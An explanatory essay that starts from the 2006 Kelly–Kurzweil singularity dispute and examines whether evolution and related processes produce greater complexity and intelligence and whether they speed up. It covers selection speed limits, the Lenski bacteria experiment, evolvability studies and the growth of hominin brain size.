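# Whether evolution and other processes can create greater intelligence than they began with, and whether they can accelerate

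## The question and the 2006 exchange between Kevin Kelly and Ray Kurzweil

In 2006 the American technology writers Kevin Kelly and Ray Kurzweil argued in print about the technological singularity, a hypothesized point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technical change faster than people can follow. They disagreed about whether this idea makes sense but agreed, at least in Kurzweil's view, that an evolutionary process can end with more complexity and intelligence than it started with. Kurzweil also predicted how fast such a process could go.

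Kelly was the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired* and a former editor of the *Whole Earth Review*. In 2006 he was drafting a book in public on a website called The Technium. Kelly (2007) explained in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* that the word is his name for technology as a single system. Kurzweil is an inventor who founded companies in optical character recognition, music synthesizers and speech recognition, and has written books of forecasts about computing since 1990. The book at issue, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out in September 2005. In it he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a merger of people with machines by 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel.

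Kurzweil took the term "singularity" from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized it in a 1993 essay. Vinge pictured a loop in which people build computers more intelligent than themselves, those computers design better ones, and progress keeps accelerating. Kurzweil's version was broader: in *Reinventing humanity*, published in February 2006, he described the singularity as a period of tremendous change that overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring about.

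Kelly made four objections in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, his essay on The Technium. First, smarter machines would not guarantee anyone the immortality Kurzweil hoped for, because intelligence alone might not overcome bodily death quickly. Second, intelligence may not be expandable without limit from the current human level, since a mind that can imagine a smarter one may still be unable to build one that can build the next. Kelly sorted minds into three types on this basis. Third, the singularity as a mathematical event is an illusion, because an exponential curve seems about to shoot upward at whatever date the chart ends. Fourth, and most important to Kelly, people inside a transition of this size cannot perceive it. He considered language and writing to be such transitions, and thought the people who acquired them noticed no break.

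Kelly added a remark, almost in passing, under the objection about curves. He wrote that if the definition of intelligence is widened to include evolution, which is a type of learning, then "intelligence has been bootstrapping itself all along", with each smart thing producing a smarter one without end. On that definition, there is no discontinuity and there are no separate points to mark on a chart. Bootstrapping here means using what a process has already produced to make something better. Kelly meant the remark to undercut the idea of a singularity, since no date is special if this process has been running since life began.

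Kurzweil answered on 3 May 2006. In his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* he gave up infinity at once. The metaphor, he wrote, refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer has trouble seeing, and densities there are large but finite. He accepted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere along the curve, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He denied that smooth growth is therefore unremarkable. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, with far larger consequences. (He also rejected one of the charts in Kelly's essay, in a dispute about logarithmic axes.)

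Kurzweil then credited Kelly with the point that an evolutionary process can create greater complexity, and greater intelligence, than existed before it. Kelly's essay contains no such sentence; the closest is his remark about bootstrapping. Kurzweil added that it is "precisely that intelligence creating process that will go into hyper drive" once people can understand, simulate and extend the methods of human intelligence. They would learn those methods by reverse-engineering the brain, or studying it to work out how it functions, and run them on computers of exponentially growing power. He expected this to take about twenty years.

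That passage joins two claims that need different evidence. The possibility claim is that a process can produce more complexity or intelligence than it began with, and one clear case is enough to establish it. The speed claim is that the process will run much faster once its most intelligent products understand how their own intelligence works. Slow gains could establish the possibility claim without supporting the speed claim. Kelly allowed for this when he wrote that greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly.

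### Variation, selection and inheritance

An evolutionary process, in the broad sense, is any process in which variants arise, some pass a test, and those that pass form the basis of the next round. These ingredients are usually called variation, selection and inheritance, and twenty coins are enough to demonstrate all three.

Suppose twenty coins lie in a row, all showing tails. In each round, someone copies the row, turns over one coin in the copy at random, and keeps whichever row has more heads for the next round. On average, it takes about 72 rounds to reach twenty heads. Throwing all twenty coins afresh each time until they all land heads takes about a million throws on average. Copying is faster because of inheritance: each round starts from the best row so far, while each fresh throw starts from nothing. Random changes and selection matter as much, because exact copies never improve,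 and without a test to choose between rows the number of heads wanders around ten.

The coins support the possibility claim in a very small way, because the row ends up better than it began, but they contradict the speed claim, because improvement slows throughout. The first head arrives in the first round, when turning over any coin is an improvement. The last takes twenty rounds on average, because the random choice has to land on the one coin in twenty that is still wrong. A row with fifteen heads doesn't help with copying or testing rows.

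One can fairly object that the gain in the coin example is not really new, because whoever chose the test had already decided that heads were good. The objection is weaker against natural selection, where nobody chooses the test and a variant passes by leaving more descendants.

### Measuring complexity and intelligence

Whether the row of coins became more complex depends on how we measure complexity. The simplest measure counts the kinds of parts. A bicycle has dozens, while a chain of a thousand identical links has one. Another measure is information, the length of the shortest description from which someone could rebuild the thing. One short instruction describes a thousand letters that alternate between A and B, but a thousand random letters have to be written out in full, so pure noise, awkwardly, scores highest.

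A third measure is functional information, defined as −log₂ F, where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do a given job at least as well as the one in hand. Each extra bit halves that fraction. If the job is to show heads, a row of twenty tails has 0 bits, because every possible row does at least as well. A row with fifteen heads has 5.6 bits, because about 2 per cent of rows match or beat it, and a row of twenty heads has 20 bits. Going from twenty tails to twenty heads therefore adds 20 bits of functional information, but it changes neither the length of the row's description nor the number of kinds of part it contains.

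Kurzweil has used more than one of these measures. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he measures function, defining the "order" of information as how well it fits a purpose, which in evolution is survival. In his reply to Kelly, he used description length. He wrote that the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the design of the brain is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. Estimates of how much complexity evolution has made will therefore differ enormously depending on whether they measure the design or the finished brain.

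Intelligence, the ability to reach a range of goals in a range of environments, is even harder to measure. Kelly's statement that a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant assumes a single scale. Suppose a calculator scores 100 at arithmetic and 0 at finding food, and a rat scores 0 and 80. Which one ranks higher depends on how much each ability counts, which can't be determined from the scores. Edge, a website of essays on science and ideas, published a piece whose author expects the greatest benefit of artificial intelligence to come from minds that think differently from people, since the world already has plenty of people. If minds differ in kind like this, it will often be wrong to call one greater than another.

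We can still test whether a process has created greater intelligence by checking abilities one at a time, but the difficulty of measuring intelligence is a bigger problem for the claim that the process can accelerate. To say that intelligence doubled in half the time it took before, we need a scale on which doubling has a clear meaning. People who try to measure the speed usually use a stand-in, such as calculations per second or the length of the tasks a machine can finish.

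### Four shapes of growth

"Hyper drive" could describe several curves. Linear growth adds the same amount at every step. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, so the doubling time never changes. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Singular growth is a kind of super-exponential growth in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

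| Step | Linear: add 1 | Exponential: double | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | Singular: 6 divided by the steps left until step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | infinite |

The singular column is the lowest in the table until step 5, when it equals the linear column, and at step 6 it has no finite value. An early sign of this is that its doubling time keeps shrinking. It takes three steps to go from 1 to 2, one and a half to go from 2 to 4, and three quarters of a step to go from 4 to 8. The super-exponential column also speeds up without limit, but it is finite at every date.

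The difference comes from feedback, in which the product of the process improves the process. If N is the size of a population and each member adds to it at a constant rate a, then dN/dt = aN, and growth is exponential. If each member's contribution also rises in proportion to N, then dN/dt = N²/C for some constant C, where the extra factor of N represents the feedback. In that case, 1/N falls in a straight line, and N becomes infinite on the date when the line reaches zero.

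World population followed such a curve for a surprisingly long time. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) reasoned that human beings, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, communicate and form coalitions, so more people might mean better technology and faster growth. They fitted a singular curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. The typical error was around 7 per cent, and the curve went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. Each doubling takes about half the time left before that date. Time reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* that von Foerster did not believe the population would really become infinite.

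The 1960 formula gives a population of about 47 billion for 2023, but the World Bank counted 8.06 billion. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. The percentage growth rate, which has to keep rising if growth is heading for a singularity, had peaked in the early 1960s, according to a mathematical biologist cited by UA.News in *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). Population therefore stayed close to the forecast for about thirty years after its percentage growth rate had stopped rising.

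Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data going back to 10,000 BCE and found several regimes where von Foerster and his colleagues had seen one. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, with the population tripling about every three thousand years. It was then mildly super-exponential until about 1700, when its speed quadrupled, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000 it followed a curve that pointed to a singularity in 2030. Since 2000 population has fallen below that curve, and he expects it to peak at about 8.2 billion. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats the episode as a loop in which people produced technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s. He thinks AI might start the loop again, because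 it could turn money directly into researchers.

Kurzweil's reply is less definite than it sounds. His Arpanet example is plain exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time, and Kelly was right that every point on such a curve looks like every other. For "hyper drive" to mean a change in the process itself, the doubling time has to shrink, either once, as it did for population around 1700, or repeatedly. Kurzweil did name a mechanism for this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he wrote that evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. He did not show how strong that feedback is, or whether it outweighs the growing difficulty of further gains.

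The same test applies to people who now say that the singularity has arrived. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several such statements from that year, by Elon Musk in January, Sam Altman of OpenAI in July and Jack Clark of Anthropic in October. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. If Kelly is right about curves, people will feel this way at any point in a long run of exponential growth, so the feeling is weak evidence. Stripe's figures are better evidence because they at least show a change in a growth rate. New sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, the largest jump the company had seen. But sign-ups measure the founding of businesses, and the period is short. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) wrote that he had gone back to his 2005 review of Kurzweil's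 book and found nearly all of the current claims already there.

### Three questions

The exchange leaves three questions to ask of any process that has produced greater capability, or that someone claims will produce it.

1. Where did the gain come from? With the coins it came from a test that somebody chose beforehand, applied to random changes. In other cases the source may be the environment, a human designer, or simply more computing power.

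2. Did the product feed back into the process? A good row of coins does nothing to improve the copying. A larger population, if von Foerster and his colleagues were right, did make further growth easier.

3. Did the process speed up? The thing to look at is the time between comparable gains, since a large total can come from steady growth. The coins slowed down from the start. Population sped up for thousands of years and then stopped doing so. Feedback does not settle the matter either way, because each improvement may help with the next one and the next one may still be harder to find.

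## Natural selection and the complexity of living things

Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old, and for most of that time it consisted of single cells. It now includes trees, squid and people. The most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, so evolution can produce greater complexity than it began with. Biologists disagree about whether anything pushes life towards complexity or whether it drifted there, and the evidence on whether the process speeds up is mixed.

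### Where the information comes from

A genome is a string of four kinds of chemical letters, called bases. Its length is a poor guide to an organism's complexity, since an onion's genome is about five times as long as a person's, and many letters can change without any effect. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) proposed measuring complexity by counting only the information a genome holds about the environment in which it evolved.

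To estimate the complexity of a genome, one lines up the genomes of a whole population and compares them position by position. If p is the share of the population that has a given letter at a position, the entropy of that position, a measure of its disorder, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the four letters. H is 2 bits when all four letters are equally common and 0 when every member of the population has the same one. The position stores 2 − H bits, and the complexity of the genome is roughly the total over all positions.

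Suppose some bacteria live on a sugar, which they digest with an enzyme. Mutations, or copying errors, occur throughout the genome. Where they don't affect survival, they accumulate until the letters are random, so those positions store no information. At a position the enzyme depends on, a cell with the wrong letter starves, so all surviving cells have the right one. That position stores 2 bits of information about the environment, because the letter matters only where that sugar is present. Now suppose a mutation lets one cell digest a second sugar as well. Its descendants take over, and a few positions that used to vary freely become fixed. The genome now holds more information, and the added information came from the environment.

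Adami and colleagues compare each mutation to a random measurement of the environment, with selection as a filter that keeps only the useful results. They argue that under certain conditions the total information in the genome can only increase. Positions that don't matter are already as random as they can be, so they have no information to lose. A mutation that damages a position that does matter lowers fitness, and its bearers die out. The only changes that last are those that fix a position that was previously free to vary. They tested this on self-copying computer programs 100 instructions long, where one such change added the equivalent of about six instructions. Duplicated genes add nothing to the total at first, but they provide space where later mutations can store information.

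The result holds only if the environment stays the same, the population is large and asexual, and an organism's fitness depends only on its own genome. When the environment changes, letters in the genome that used to matter stop mattering, and *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, an earlier paper on the same measure, states that complexity then generally falls. The bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a complexity of a little under a million base pairs in the nasal passages it infects, but close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive in those environments.

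Two papers criticize this measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) argues that it counts information about the environment in general, so it may include the effects of local quirks in how mutations arise as well as those of selection. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) suggests that it may track how uniform or specialized a species is more than how complex it is. Both criticisms seem fair, but they apply to the measure, not to the mechanism by which unequal survival leaves a record of the environment in the genome.

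### How much information selection can supply

Selection works only through some individuals leaving more descendants than others, which limits how fast it can accumulate information. Suppose a population stays the same size and one offspring in k survives to breed. A variant does best when all its offspring survive, so its share of the population can grow by at most a factor of k in each generation. A variant that starts with a share x therefore needs at least log₂(1/x) / log₂(k) generations to take over. Singling it out from the rest takes log₂(1/x) bits, by the same reasoning that gave a row of twenty heads 20 bits. Dividing the bits by the minimum number of generations gives a limit of log₂(k) bits per generation.

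If half the offspring survive, natural selection can add at most 1 bit of information per generation. At that rate, a variant carried by one individual in 1,024, which represents 10 bits, needs at least ten generations to spread to everyone. If a pair has sixteen children and two survive, the limit is 3 bits, an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

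Actual rates should be lower, since many deaths have nothing to do with genes. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1957 that the number of deaths it takes to spread a variant through a population hardly depends on how strongly selection favours it. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted this number of deaths into bits of genetic information. He put the standard rate at about 0.29 bits per generation, and the total accumulated in the higher animals since the beginning of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago by his dating, at around 10⁸ bits. That is about 12 million bytes, less than half of Kurzweil's lowest figure for the compressed human genome.

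The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that the derivation fails for species that reproduce sexually because it follows one variant at a time. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If G = 10,000, the average genome in a random starting population has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 positions, in a single generation.

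A population without sex can also make that first gain, as selection favours the best of its starting genomes. But it soon runs out of differences to select among and then depends on new mutations, so its gains settle at roughly 1 bit per generation. In a sexual population, recombination shuffles the parents' genes in their offspring. This keeps restoring the differences, so the gains stay of the order of √G. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that would be up to 10,000 bits per generation.

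Robert Worden, who had derived a limit close to the old one in 1995 with sex included, did not accept this. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) attacked the assumption that fitness is a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, and if one fails the rest are useless. Fitness therefore behaves more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. The same holds for an eye or a brain. He also complained that MacKay never defined the information he was counting. Worden's own measure counts only differences that show up in bodies and behaviour, and he uses the low limit to argue that human intelligence required very little new design. Yudkowsky, who had also argued for the low limit, added a note to his post saying that a simulation with sexual reproduction was failing to match it.

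Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, supplied the missing definition. They compare what a population evolves into under selection with what it would have become by chance alone. If selection settles n letters exactly, that makes 2n bits, but it may also just tilt the odds at a great many positions, and those fractions of a bit count as well. They then proved that the gain in one generation is at most N × C, or 2N × C if selection acts on the choice of both parents. N is the size of the population, and C measures how unequally its members reproduce:

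C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the share of each genotype and w its fitness relative to the average. If half the population breeds, w is 2 for the breeders and 0 for the others, so C is 1 bit, which is the old limit. The new ceiling is N times higher.

Strong selection wastes nearly all of that allowance. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a good variant and only that individual breeds. The variant takes over in one generation, a gain of 10 bits. But selection used 10 bits to determine the parent of each of the 1,024 offspring, and all those choices carried the same information. Weak selection on many positions in the genome is far more efficient and uses nearly all of the allowance. Hledík and colleagues calculate that in a population with an effective size of 10,000, roughly that of human ancestors, selection could in theory determine a tenth of the human genome in a million generations,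 with very little selection in each generation. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some was later reversed.

Keeping information also takes continued selection, since mutation erodes it. In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genetic positions each maintained 88 bits with selection measuring 0.0012 bits per generation. Selection barely affected any single position, but the small effects together shifted the trait far from where chance would have left it.

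This seems to narrow the dispute between Worden and MacKay. Fitness that is a product of many factors is not an obstacle in itself, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and Hledík and colleagues used this kind of fitness in their simulations. Many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects, and for those the old limit is much too low. Worden's objection still applies to a new enzyme or organ that is useless until several parts are in place. In such cases, recombination can break up a good combination as easily as make one.

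### Whether complexity tends to rise

Selection can store information in genomes without making bodies more complex. Adami and colleagues wrote that storing more information must surely lead to more complex bodies, but they did not show it. They also quote the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea on the fossil evidence: "Something may be increasing. But is it complexity?"

In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould argued that the history of life can be explained without any push towards complexity. He pictured a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The wall stops him on one side, so he always ends up in the gutter. Life likewise began near a wall, the minimum complexity a cell needs to live. Lineages could not become much simpler, but nothing stopped them from becoming more complex, so average and maximum complexity both rose even though no lineage had any tendency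 to become more complex. Gould's main evidence was that bacteria, which are still close to the minimum, remain the most common organisms on Earth.

This kind of spread slows down. In a simple random walk away from a wall, the average distance grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. (The record holder may do better, because the number of lineages grows as well.)

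In 1994, McShea proposed three tests for telling a driven trend, in which increases in complexity outnumber decreases throughout, from a passive one, in which complexity spreads upwards only because it can't fall below a minimum. If the trend is driven, the simplest members of a group should tend to disappear over time. Descendants should be more complex than their ancestors more often than simpler, even well above the minimum. And a branch of the family tree that sits far above the minimum should still show a long tail towards complexity, since the minimum can't be responsible for it there.

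The results depend on the group. McShea measured how much the vertebrae differ along the spine in several groups of mammals, and found about as many decreases as increases. In ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, Saunders and colleagues (1999) measured how intricately the walls inside the shell folded, and found that descendants were more than twice as likely to be more complex than their ancestors as to be simpler. Adamowicz and colleagues (2008) also found a driven trend in crustaceans, where many separate lineages evolved more types of limb. For life as a whole, the minimum has not moved, which favours Gould, but driven trends can still occur within an overall passive pattern. Gould's account also covers only how lineages spread. It doesn't explain how a working eye evolves, which requires selection whether or not there is a trend.

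McShea later came to think there is a push toward complexity after all, though it has nothing to do with selection. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the zero-force evolutionary law, which holds that wherever there is variation and inheritance, parts tend to become more different from one another unless something prevents it. The pickets of a new fence are all alike, but over the years each collects its own stains and chips. McShea and Brandon's measure of complexity counts differences between parts and ignores what the parts do, so the old fence is more complex than the new one. In the same way, random mutations will make an organism's repeated parts or duplicate genes diverge.

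Fleming and McShea (2013) tested the idea on laboratory fruit flies, whose mutants are sheltered from most natural selection. As predicted, the mutants were more complex than ordinary flies. Random divergence has also produced working machinery. The pump that moves acid across membranes in cells contains a ring of proteins, with two kinds of protein in most animals and three in fungi. Finnigan and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the ancestral proteins and found that one gene had duplicated, after which each copy lost the ability to fit in some of the places the original could fill. The cell then needed both copies, so the ring had become more complex, but it worked no better. The law's main weakness for present purposes is that a tendency towards complexity in this sense is no evidence of a tendency towards greater capability. A mutant fly with mismatched wings, for example, counts as more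 complex than a healthy one.

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry focused on eight large steps more than on any trend. These steps include the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the origin of cells with a nucleus, sex, multicellular bodies, insect colonies and human language. After many of them, things that had reproduced on their own could do so only as parts of something larger. The mitochondria in human cells, for example, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live outside cells. Several of the steps also changed how information passes from one generation to the next.

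The two men saw no theoretical reason why lineages should become more complex with time, and thought that most had not. The transitions happened because they gave the smaller units immediate advantages, and then proved hard to undo. Some transitions may be fairly easy. Multicellular life has evolved more than twenty times, and Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) got single-celled yeast to form multicellular clusters within sixty days by selecting for cells that sank quickly. The cell with a nucleus seems to have evolved only once, and one case is not enough to tell whether that was likely.

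*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), by a group of scientists and philosophers led by Michael Wong and Robert Hazen, proposes a law of increasing functional information. Under this law, if many different configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions, the system's functional information will increase. The group meant the law to cover non-living things too. In their terms, a mineral that lasts has been selected for persistence. Earth's starting material had a couple of dozen kinds of mineral, and Earth now has about 6,000.

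Functional information is easy to calculate for a row of coins, but biologists can measure it only in the simplest cases, not for an animal such as a horse. Carothers and colleagues (2004) measured it for eleven RNA molecules that bind a particular compound. Binding ten times as tightly took about 10 more bits, which means that such molecules are roughly a thousand times rarer. The law is also close to a restatement of what selection means, because if a test keeps the arrangements that do a job best, arrangements that do it well will become more common. It doesn't predict how fast this happens or whether the jobs will become more demanding.

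Evolution does not always increase complexity, and some parasites have become much simpler than their ancestors. Myxozoans, which infect fish, descend from animals related to jellyfish but have shrunk to a few cells. One of them, a parasite of salmon, has lost its mitochondrial genome and with it the ability to use oxygen. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that lives in people, has about 500 genes, far fewer than the free-living bacteria it descends from. These organisms are well adapted to living in a host. Because the host provides food and shelter, they no longer need genes for finding food or building a cell wall. Selection removes such genes, or mutations destroy them once selection no longer preserves them.

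A supporter of Wong and Hazen's law can reply that a parasite has gained functional information for living in a host, even as its genome and body shrank. That may be true, but then the law has little to do with complexity in the sense of more parts or abilities. On the evidence so far, selection reliably makes organisms better at surviving where they are, whether by making them more complex or less.

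### Whether natural selection speeds up

The limit on how fast selection can supply information depends on the number of breeding individuals, how unequally they reproduce, and how long a generation takes. Greater complexity does not obviously improve any of these. Large, complex animals mostly have smaller populations and longer generations than bacteria, which lowers their limit per year. Sex is the main exception, because in this case at least, a trait that evolved raises the amount of information selection can supply.

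The best evidence on whether improvement gets faster or slower comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and kept them in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples, which they can later revive to make the bacteria compete against their ancestors. The populations have now gone through more than 75,000 generations.

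Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) analysed the first 50,000 generations. By then the average population grew about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor when the two competed. They compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law, in which fitness relative to the ancestor after t generations is (bt + 1)ᵃ, with b about 0.005 and a just under 0.1. The power law fitted better, and when they fitted it to the early data alone, it predicted the later data well. Under the power law, fitness keeps rising without limit, but ever more slowly. With an exponent this small, doubling the time adds only about 7 per cent to fitness, so each further 7 per cent takes about twice as long as the last.

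Their explanation is that a beneficial mutation helps less in a cell that is already fit, and that large improvements tend to spread first. This is like the row of coins, except that the bacteria have no known perfect score. The mathematician John Baez shows in *information geometry 16* that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness, so a population whose members differ little in fitness learns slowly. The constant environment also matters, because bacteria in a flask of glucose face the same problem every day. In nature, new predators, diseases and climates keep making old adaptations inadequate, so fitness gains need not shrink in this way.

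The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, cells that could do so appeared in one flask, and the population grew several times larger on the new food. No one could have predicted this from the curve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) regrew the population from cells frozen at different points in its history. Citrate users evolved again, but almost only from cells frozen after generation 20,000, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made the step possible. The immediate cause was a duplication that put an existing citrate-transporter gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

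Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) got citrate-using *E. coli* in as few as a dozen generations by selecting for the ability directly. The long wait in Lenski's experiment therefore had as much to do with the conditions in his flasks as with the difficulty of the step, which weakens the case for treating it as a small major transition. The new food still gave the bacteria new problems to solve, which a smooth curve of fitness on glucose could not show.

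The same experiment contains some evidence that evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation, can itself evolve. Six of the twelve populations acquired defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. They gained fitness somewhat faster as a result, but most later evolved lower rates again, since most mutations do harm. In *Evolvability, observed*, Akst reported for *The Scientist* on another case, involving rival strains from early in one population. Woods and colleagues (2011) found that the strains that eventually won had been less fit at generation 500 than the ones they displaced. When they reran the competition from frozen cells, the eventual winners again tended to improve more, because their early mutations had left more room for later ones.

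Selection did not favour evolvability for its own sake over many rounds in either case. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports an experiment designed to make it do so. The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a mat on the surface of its liquid by making cellulose. Each lineage had to evolve repeatedly, by mutation, between making cellulose and not making it. A lineage that failed to produce the required type in time went extinct, and a copy of a surviving lineage took its place. Selection therefore acted both on cells, which had to grow, and on lineages, which had to keep changing. The experiment ran for three years with four groups of eight lineages.

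One group died out. Two others evolved mutation rates more than 300 times the normal level across the whole genome, much like Lenski's populations. In the fourth group, the overall mutation rate stayed normal, but the rate in one gene, which helps control cellulose, rose about 10,000-fold. Mutations in 84 genes flipped the cells from one state to the other. At first these mutations were spread across many genes, but over time more and more of them fell on this one. A series of them happened to make the cell read the gene more often, which also makes copying errors more likely.

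Then a seven-letter stretch of the gene doubled. The extra letters shifted how the rest of the gene was read, which switched it off. Repeated stretches are easy to miscopy, so a later slip could remove the extra copy and switch the gene on again. Cells with the doubled stretch were about five times as likely to survive the next change as cells with any other mutation. Where changes in the repeat switched the gene on and off, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 per cent per change. Barnett and colleagues then made the test harder by using populations a thirtieth of the size and allowing one day to switch. Lineages evolved up to 16 extra copies of the stretch, and the more copies a lineage had, the more likely it was to survive.

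Selection had improved the supply of variation it acts on, and each extra copy made further copies more likely, which is the kind of feedback that matters for the claim about speed. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a later review, treats the result as proof that evolvability can be a direct target of selection. It happened in one of four groups, under rules that the researchers themselves call contrived. They expect such strict conditions to be rare in nature. Bacteria that have to keep changing their surface to escape a host's immune system are a likely exception, and many of them do have repeats of this kind.

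The bacteria got faster at moving between two states that their ancestors had already reached. Selection can prepare a lineage for a problem that keeps coming back, but not for one that has never occurred. However, the faster switching also came with some other adaptation. When the repeat caused the switch out of the mat-forming state, 21 per cent of the changes came with additional mutations, against 6 per cent otherwise, and at least some of those mutations were useful. Barnett and colleagues think that cells that solved the familiar problem early had time left to adapt to other things.

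## The evolution of the human brain

Unlike the bacteria in that experiment, people can prepare for things that have never happened to anyone, such as a first landing on the Moon. Evolution, which has no foresight, could produce animals with foresight because every step brought an immediate advantage.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described these steps in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). The simplest animals have responses fixed by their genes, so a bad response to a new danger kills them and only the species improves. An animal that can learn tries several responses during its life and repeats the ones that work, though a bad one may still kill it. An animal with an inner model of its surroundings can try responses in its head and reject the fatal ones. For planning to evolve, selection only had to favour animals whose guesses about the next few seconds were slightly better than their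 rivals'.

Trying out plans in the head is a kind of variation and selection in which each round takes seconds instead of a generation. This is the clearest case so far of a slow process producing a much faster one. Mental planning didn't speed up genetic evolution, however, and brains took millions of years to grow larger.

### How brain size changed

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Brains don't fossilize, but the inside of a skull shows how large a brain it held. Most of the volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The volumes for living people and chimpanzees come from *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*.

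| Group | When it lived | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | about 7 million years ago | 350 |
| *Australopithecus* | about 3 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 years ago | 465–610 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 years ago | 430 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Palaeolithic | tens of thousands of years ago | 1,499 |
| *Homo sapiens* | today | 1,350 |
| Chimpanzees | today | 385 |

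Brains took about four million years to grow from 350 to 450 ml, a doubling time of roughly 11 million years. They then took about three million years to grow from 450 to 1,499 ml, a doubling time of 1.7 million years, so growth sped up. It later stopped, and on these figures brains are now about a tenth smaller than they were in the late Palaeolithic. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* kept small brains while their relatives had large ones.

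Researchers disagree about whether the growth was smooth. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested whether brains grew within species or only when new species appeared. They collected 285 skull volumes and repeated their analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree, because the dates, body weights and species of many fossils are uncertain. Later skulls of a species tended to be larger than earlier ones, whereas they would be about the same size if brains had grown only when new species appeared. After allowing for body size, the researchers found no separate trend from one species to the next.

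They also found that growth was faster in later species, with slow growth in *Australopithecus africanus* and the fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues note that this fits a feedback loop in which larger brains made social life, culture, technology or language more useful, and those made larger brains more useful. But they didn't test for such a loop, and an outside cause could also have produced the pattern. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* links the largest jump in brain size, an increase of about 80 per cent when *Homo erectus* appeared, to a time when short-lived lakes covered much of the East African Rift.

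Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped skulls into intervals of 100,000 years and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each preceded by a long period with little change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* treats such pauses as evidence against the idea that social or other processes within species caused the growth. There is better evidence that growth accelerated than that it was smooth. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* found that models in which brain size relative to body size evolved at an increasing rate fit the data better than models with a constant rate.

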